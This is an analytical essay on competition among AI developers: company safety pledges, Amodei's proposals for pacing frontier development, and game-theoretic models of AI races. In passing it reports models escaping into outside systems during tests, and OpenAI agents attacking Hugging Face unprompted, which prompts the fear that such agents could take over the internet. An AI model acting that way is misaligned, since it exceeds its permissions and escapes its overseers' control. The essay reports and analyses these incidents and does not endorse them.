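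OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to finishing first, and to help it instead, is stronger than most companies would make. A developer that cares only that somebody careful finishes first should be glad to help a careful rival that is ahead, and its withdrawal would give that rival more time. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were, so a company that thought poorly of its rivals would never have to keep the promise.

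The Charter's promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the board then discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, the merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days. The board did not publicly present the merger as a way to keep the Charter's promise. OpenAI has not since announced that it would step aside for anyone, although Anthropic describes itself in almost exactly the Charter's terms.

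### Anthropic and the race to the top

In its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic worried that competitive races would lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. It blamed no one by name, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT just over three months earlier and Google was hurrying to respond. Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It said that if alignment turned out to be close to impossible, it would sound the alarm and try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

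Anthropic gave investors a different message. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that believes the race is winner-take-all can still be careful, but it has a strong reason not to fall behind. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests.

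Anthropic calls its approach a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press can sometimes have the same effect, and that companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

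Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and said it would temporarily pause the training of more powerful ones if its precautions fell behind. OpenAI published its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This sequence is the best public evidence that a careful developer can influence its competitors, but it is hard to know how much Anthropic contributed because governments were asking for such policies at the same time.

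Companies can copy weaker promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

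A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while a careless company is level with it, the careless company takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But such a pledge gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's rivals can also release it from the pledge by catching up. People who had supported the company because it would stop if necessary now had a promise that depended on how fast OpenAI and Google were moving.

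### From rival companies to rival countries

In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the benefits of AI that also proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage over authoritarian states in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its plan to promote democracy.

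Amodei repeated the case to the incoming Trump administration in January 2025. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for strong export controls and predicted that by 2027 AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wrote an essay on export controls because people were misreading the release. Costs had been falling across the industry for years, so a cheaper model was to be expected.

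By 2026 Amodei's opinion was also Anthropic's policy. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company declares that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". It thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid wasting it.

The switch from companies to countries makes the rival easier to identify, but it also makes the meaning of "careful" less clear. The 2023 documents were chiefly about accidents and loss of control, which can happen in a democracy too. In September 2026 Amodei combined this worry with the one about rival countries, writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). This gave the US companies too much credit, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed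 or confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

The incidents show that a company can worry about losing control of its models and still fail to contain them during a test. The four companies are not necessarily equally careless, since some incidents were much worse than others and outsiders know about them partly because the companies reported them.

In a few cases the companies responded by slowing down. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI stopped more of its work on its most capable models after further trouble with its agents. These pauses were short and partial, but both companies made them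 while competing closely with each other, which for Anthropic was more than its revised policy seemed to require.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026 that the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, the autocracies would continue. The one exception he allowed was that democracies could deny chips to autocracies and use some of the time this gained them to build AI more carefully.

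In September Amodei made the exception his main proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He told every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had been its own.

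"Pacing" does not mean stopping. Training and technical progress would go on, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
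2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so this step needs government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They matter for the other two steps, since no company will hold back for long if it suspects that its rivals are cheating. Checking on another country is much harder. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes the four levels of possible coordination with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei models a speed limit on self-improvement on the SALT agreements, in which the United States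 and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

He also sets a limit on how much the democracies can slow down. As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks they can slow only by the length of the lead that US companies hold over Chinese ones, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". China, he writes, could then dominate the democracies militarily. (Bauschard finds this more asserted than demonstrated, and KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) records the Chinese foreign ministry calling it fearmongering.)

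The plan depends on how long the lead over China is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and even one year is nearly twice that lead. By his own rule, democracies would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

Amodei wants both an American lead over China and China's cooperation. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and would achieve this by refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to widen the lead significantly over the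 next three to five years, if governments and companies carry them out well. But China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Amodei does not have a good answer to this, and perhaps nobody does.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could slow down without an agreement by more than the six or seven months that Amodei's rule implies. Chinese developers train on the outputs of US models and reuse methods that US companies have already shown to work. Without these advantages, they would be about 13 or 14 months behind. If US companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. If US companies used less computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies would not find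 other ways to make progress without anyone to follow.

### How the other companies answered

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he added that the companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, describes Musk as a former vocal critic of Anthropic and lists Hassabis among those who agreed that the pace should be slower. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the use of independent evaluators but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and more widely.

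Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and that Meta was already careful enough on its own. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Of these five leaders, only Altman promised anything specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk did not outline any policy. The agreement was also less sudden than it seemed. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had raised the possibility of a slowdown, that in July Altman had done the same, and that Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for government help with pacing AI development.

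The evaluators have since started work. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the companies have not given the evaluators everything an employee can see, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Companies often keep only the main part of a promise in this way, and outsiders have to take their word about whatever they withhold.

### Part 2 and the denial of the race

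Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines federal legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic took some first steps on its own, including the six-week delay of its next flagship model.

He also tries to correct what he regards as a misunderstanding of the company's strategy, that the race to the top means finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He writes that the company is supposed to prove that responsible practices are possible and let the market spread them. Anthropic does not need to finish first if that is all it is doing.

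But he makes two admissions that revive the older argument that the careful developer must be first. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, although being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This applies the older argument to countries, with democracies as the careful party. He no longer claims, at least in public, that Anthropic must win, but he still claims that democracies must.

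Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is in two races at once, a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and draws other companies into both. Since Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the downsides. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Without that answer, a reader can't tell whether Amodei objects to a pause because he thinks China would cheat or because he doesn't want one.

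People also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this would take many years of slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that the US lead is far too short for that, so an international agreement is probably unavoidable. If Lifland is right, even an American industry that followed all five principles would not have enough time.

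### Did the people who feared the race start it?

A common charge against these companies is that their founders caused the danger they were warning about, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. Hassabis and Legg found DeepMind's first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because of DeepMind, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because of OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

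The same people also did some of the crucial research. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend billions. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method of training models on human preferences, which they regarded as alignment research. That method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a mass product. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, Nadella said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

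The companies reply, as Altman did in his first email, that somebody would have built it anyway. There is evidence for this too. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without OpenAI's help. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. Chip makers were producing faster processors every year for other reasons, and large technology companies in the United States and China were already spending heavily on AI. Somebody would very likely have put these together by now.

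I don't think safety advocates created the AI race single-handedly, but they very probably made it faster and more crowded. Google, the leading company at the time, held back its chatbot, which suggests that it was in no hurry. It began to hurry when OpenAI, which was founded to be safer than Google, became a competitor. Some reply that AI was coming anyway, but that doesn't address whether it came sooner because of safety advocates.

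Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous behaviour of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the years already spent racing were worth less than the years that remain. This is a fair point about alignment research, but a weaker one about laws, treaties and methods of verification, which governments can work on before dangerous models exist. Each new company has also added another party that would have to agree to a slowdown.

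Any estimate of how much time the world lost is a guess, but Amodei now says that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, it matters a lot whether the careful companies have already made the world lose that much time.

### What the documents cannot show about motives

Critics often say the companies' talk of safety is a sales pitch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slower race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that readings of Amodei's essay range from a marketing ploy to a warning that doesn't go far enough, and chooses to take his worries at face value.

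Company documents can't show whether a founder's professed caution is sincere, because a cynical founder would publish much the same essay. A reputation for caution attracts staff and customers, and may attract gentler regulation. Several people also edit such documents, for different purposes. *Core Views* and the pitch to investors each probably reflected what someone at Anthropic honestly thought in early 2023.

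Private emails are somewhat better evidence. Altman was saying that AI was inevitable before OpenAI had any product to sell, so he did not invent the argument later as an excuse for selling one. But he was also trying to recruit Musk, and the email was likely to appeal to someone rich who was known to be afraid of AI and of Google. Trial exhibits are also selective, because each side picks the ones that help it. In private notes from 2017, which came out in the same lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. People can want both to save the world and to be rich, and a document is unlikely to show which motive was decisive.

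Sacrifices by the company are more informative. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not. Even sacrifices can be ambiguous. The six-week delay in November may have annoyed Anthropic's new shareholders, but the company announced it eleven days after listing its shares and collecting their money, in an essay that asked Congress to put limits on its competitors as well.

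## What models of a race say about a careful leader

In 2008, Carl Shulman warned that biased people would misapply the case for cutting precautions to beat a reckless rival. He later helped model the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how much safety a developer can maintain when rivals are close behind. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the short report, *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and later models of AI races build on it. Modellers decide what each developer in a model wants, so they can study how much good sincerity would do, though they can't show whether a real company is sincere.

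### How the race works

Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

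A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival succeeding. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If sincere, OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside for a careful rival would imply an enmity close to 0.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The trailing team reasons as follows:

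1. If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the trailing team.
2. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *D*.
3. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than *D*/*e*.

The highest level of safety the leader can maintain is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula for the case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities.

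With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader started with full safety, the trailing team could win with safety just under 0.8, so the leader would cut its precautions slightly to stay ahead. The trailing team would then cut its own further, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.4. At that point, the trailing team would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than staying behind (half of 0.4, or 0.2). If enmity were only 0.2, the trailing team would never gain by overtaking, and the leader could take every precaution.

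### Enmity, the number of teams and information

The trailing team's enmity limits the leader's safety, so a leader has a practical reason not to make its rivals hate it. The 2013 report recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and remarks that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." It doesn't discuss what developers say about each other in public, but one can infer from the model that calling a rival reckless may be dangerous if it makes the rival more hostile. In the example, when enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

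The inference needs some care, because accusing a rival of recklessness is about how likely it is to fail, while enmity is about how bad it would be if the rival succeeded. People often make both complaints together. Finding out whether public accusations make companies or countries more willing to take risks requires evidence that the model can't provide.

More teams usually make things worse, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The more surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability (including their own), races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which everybody knows everything. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

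| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The race is never more dangerous when teams don't know where they stand than when they do. A team without this information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows that the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. A team that knows a rival is just ahead also knows that a small cut would be enough to win. Learning that it has a large lead can make a team more careful, but this only partly offsets the added danger, because safety can't go above 1 in the model.

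There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, two teams that know everything can be safer than two that know only their own capabilities (42% against 56% in the table). Extra teams can also help if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Conscience, mistakes and regulators

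The report lists several simplifications, including that all the teams have the same level of enmity toward each other and know exactly how safe they are. The most important one for the careful-first argument is that no team has a conscience. They all want the same things, and the leader takes more precautions than the others would only because its lead allows it to.

It is easy to add a crude difference in conscience to the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. One kind of rival takes only as much risk as it needs to win. Another is reckless by nature and sets its safety at 0.1 whatever anyone else does. A careful leader can race, or it can insist on full safety and accept that it may lose. The chances of disaster are roughly:

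| | Leader races | Leader insists on full safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rival takes only the risk it needs | 60% | 20% |
| Rival is always reckless | 70% | 90% |

If the rival is reckless, the leader should race. It can win with safety just under 0.3, which is bad but better than letting the rival win with 0.1. People who make the careful-first argument have this case in mind, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may win the race. But if the rival takes only the risk it needs, a stubborn leader loses the race and the world is much safer, because the rival can then win without cutting its precautions below 0.8.

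If a leader must decide whether to race before it knows which rival it faces, but can adjust its precautions afterwards, racing lowers the danger only if the leader is more than about 67% sure that the rival is reckless by nature. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but the leader always needs some minimum level of confidence. It could misjudge its rival, and Shaya Zarkesh complained that Anthropic's staff had a motive to think badly of their competitors. A leader can also misjudge itself. If it believes that its safety is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, the chance of disaster if it wins is 90%, the same as if the reckless rival had won.

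The 2013 model has no regulator either. Suppose one could measure safety and required both teams to keep it above 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, the leader could then take every precaution and still win, because the trailing team could not legally cut enough corners to catch up. A developer that is both careful and ahead should therefore favor such a rule, provided somebody can enforce it on everyone. The difficulty is that nobody can yet measure safety nearly that well.

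### The Chicago paper on competition

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between companies with limited resources. A company that spends more on safety lowers the risk of doom but has less to spend on speed, so it takes longer and is less likely to reach AGI first. They assume that companies see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for all of them.

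Their main result is that splitting the same total resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each company puts a larger share into speed. There is also a critical number of companies above which the expected value of building AGI for a company turns from positive to negative, yet the companies still race.

A company may race to build AGI even when the expected value of winning is negative. As an invented example, suppose that safe AGI would be worth 100 to the company that built it, that a catastrophe would be worth −100 to every company, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. AGI is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 to the winner. But a company that stays out while others build it can expect −60, so it would rather race, even though every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push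 AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This helps to explain why executives warn about AI and keep building it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation because rules that bind all of them reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the model, even a selfish company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down.

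In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few companies, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances, but not in all.

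A new company that intends to be careful could do harm or good. If it competes for the prize like the others, it divides the industry further, and everyone spends more on speed. If it can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they should slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic both joined the race as the careful alternative to another developer, so it matters which case applies to them. The result about splitting resources doesn't fit their history exactly, because it assumes the industry's total resources are fixed, and both companies attracted a lot of new money.

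*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause a race to the bottom but can also make companies wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. The finding about waiting may apply better to a company deciding when to release a product than to one trying to reach AGI first, because the winner of that race may leave nothing for those who waited.

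### Races in which developers can react

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, but real developers watch each other for years and can slow down or speed up at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster is possible only when the better of the two AIs exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

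The companies care only about profit, but they may still hold back. Under a strategy the paper calls pacing, a company that is behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. At levels in between, both are stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

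In the middle range, where two companies could settle into either pattern, a widely believed story that everyone will race might help make them race. The paper doesn't test this, and company executives presumably have better information about their rivals than slogans. But this is one way talk about AI could affect its development without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. The longer a company can hide what its AI can do, the harder it is to sustain pacing, because a company that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is compatible with the 2013 result. In a single decision, a team that knows its rival's capability can tell how much risk it needs to take to win. In a long race, that knowledge also lets a company catch a rival that is cheating, which makes cheating less worthwhile. Since real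 races are long, Fudenberg and Koh's result is a better guide to whether outside evaluators should see companies' unreleased models.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that circumstances can matter more than character. People played a simplified race, and after one player acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. Players' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for who was ahead and what had already happened. Attitude to risk differs from conscience, and no player could cause a real catastrophe, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a careful person would behave very differently after falling behind.

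Countries may be in a similar position. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause because each fears catastrophe more than it hopes to gain.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each is afraid of being the only one to stop.
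- The leader pauses and the state behind it races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

In the last of these, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader is far enough ahead to pause, while the follower can win only by taking the risk. An observer might call the leader careful and the follower reckless, but the two states needn't differ in character, and their behaviour might change if they swapped places.

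The models disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, if a state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be much worse than losing to its rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe cancels out because it falls on both sides equally, so greater danger does not deter either side. The models differ mainly in what a state thinks its own restraint would achieve. If the rival would build the same dangerous AI anyway, restraint looks pointless however bad the AI would be. The wider dispute over pausing depends partly on such assumptions, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that pausing becomes stable in more cases if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

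### When a careful leader lowers the danger

A lead helps if the developer uses it to slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much this might help in a race between countries. In its main scenario, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. The figure falls to 29% if the leading country pauses alone at the best moment and works on safety, but that country has at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause for 24 months, the figure falls to 6.7%.

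These numbers support careful leadership over a plain race, and an agreement over both, but they depend heavily on the scenario. If the most dangerous period of AI development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the leader's pause alone would leave a 49% chance of catastrophe. A shorter lead would probably also help less, and ChinaTalk estimates the American lead over China at six or seven months, about half the lead in the model.

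Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging for companies. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, while the others bear part of the extra danger. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project with 18 months of racing and a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a research rule that applied to all three developers would spread the same progress over 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

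If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the danger falls by much less than under the common rule. Depending on how the prize works, the others may not slow down at all. This is weaker than the hope expressed in the Chicago paper that one company's commitment would lead to a safer race, though both models allow for some effect. Devoting more computing power to safety research without slowing down doesn't help enough either. If every company raised the share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%.

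Gan does not claim to have measured any of these risks, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies in the model race at an assumed speed. The comparison between one company's restraint and everyone's is more useful than the percentages. If rivals would be just as reckless without the careful company, its lead is worth having, even if the benefit is modest. If they are rushing largely because it is ahead, slowing down to let them catch up might reduce the danger.

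## The 2026 dispute over whether careful developers should stop

On October 31, 2026, Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, starting a public quarrel over whether a careful company should give up its lead. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argued against people who tell careful developers to stop regardless of what their rivals do. At least four replies appeared in the next five weeks, some from people who had admired him for years.

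### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Alexander sorts a list of plans by the AI Futures Project into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Researchers could use the time to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments could "fortify" the pause so that it lasted indefinitely.

Plan C is the fallback if the world doesn't agree to a global pause. Under it, the careful companies would stay ahead, pause together near the dangerous point, and "burn the lead" on alignment research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but says he can't think of a better one for that situation.

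He prefers Plan A and had already defended it in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue he published in March 2026. In the dialogue, a supporter proposes a pause in which the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres. The opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China, without noticing that the supporter agrees.

The two plans need different preparations. Plan A needs an alarmed public, well-informed politicians and technology to detect cheating. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes one recent proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Plan C needs careful companies that are well ahead, have good alignment teams and will actually stop when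 the time comes.

Until about 2023, Alexander says, people in AI safety thought Plan A had little chance and prepared for Plan C. ChatGPT woke up the public, and they rightly put more effort into Plan A. He thinks they have now gone too far. Newcomers don't know that anyone ever took Plan C seriously, or they suspect a plot to speed up AI. He attributes three demands to supporters of SURA:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
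- Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to race on.

His main objection is that the people making these demands have no plan for a race that continues anyway. Only developers who already worry about the danger are likely to comply, so the lead would pass to those who don't worry, leaving no careful developer in front to carry out Plan C.

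At least one prominent campaigner, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes something like the second demand. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told the podcast host Liron Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She had called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company. Her group does have a Plan A, an international treaty to pause frontier development, but Alexander is asking what happens if that fails.

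Invented numbers can illustrate his worry. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a pause and 40% under Plan C. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 50%. Suppose also that if the careful companies stop permanently, a careless one takes the lead and the 40% falls to 30%. Stopping would then improve the overall chance only if their example raised the chance of a global pause from 20% to more than 33%.

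The answer changes greatly if alignment is very hard. Suppose Plan C has only a 4% chance of working with the careful companies and a 3% chance without them. Raising the chance of a global pause by one percentage point would then be more than enough to justify stopping. Two people who agree about the politics can therefore still disagree about whether a company should stop, if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

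### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied on November 3 that Alexander had refuted a weak version of the idea, and had admitted as much deep in his own post. Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, defends a pause on these terms:

- The company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale research on capabilities too.
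- It defines the pause itself, to suit its existing teams and projects, and says that it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time.
- It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
- It resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

Irving disputes the premise that a company that stops alone has left the race. In his account, it loses some of its lead and then resumes work. In the example above, if a failed pause cut Plan C's chances from 40% to 38% instead of 30%, trying to pause would be justified if it raised the chance of a global pause by just over three percentage points.

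Irving also disagrees that a company will always agree more readily to stop if its rivals do than to stop first. The conditional promise requires nothing until somebody else acts, but to keep it, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition or are about to, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that pauses on its own terms only has to decide to do it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who distrusts Anthropic, more bluntly dismisses the slowdown pledge that Anthropic made in June, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

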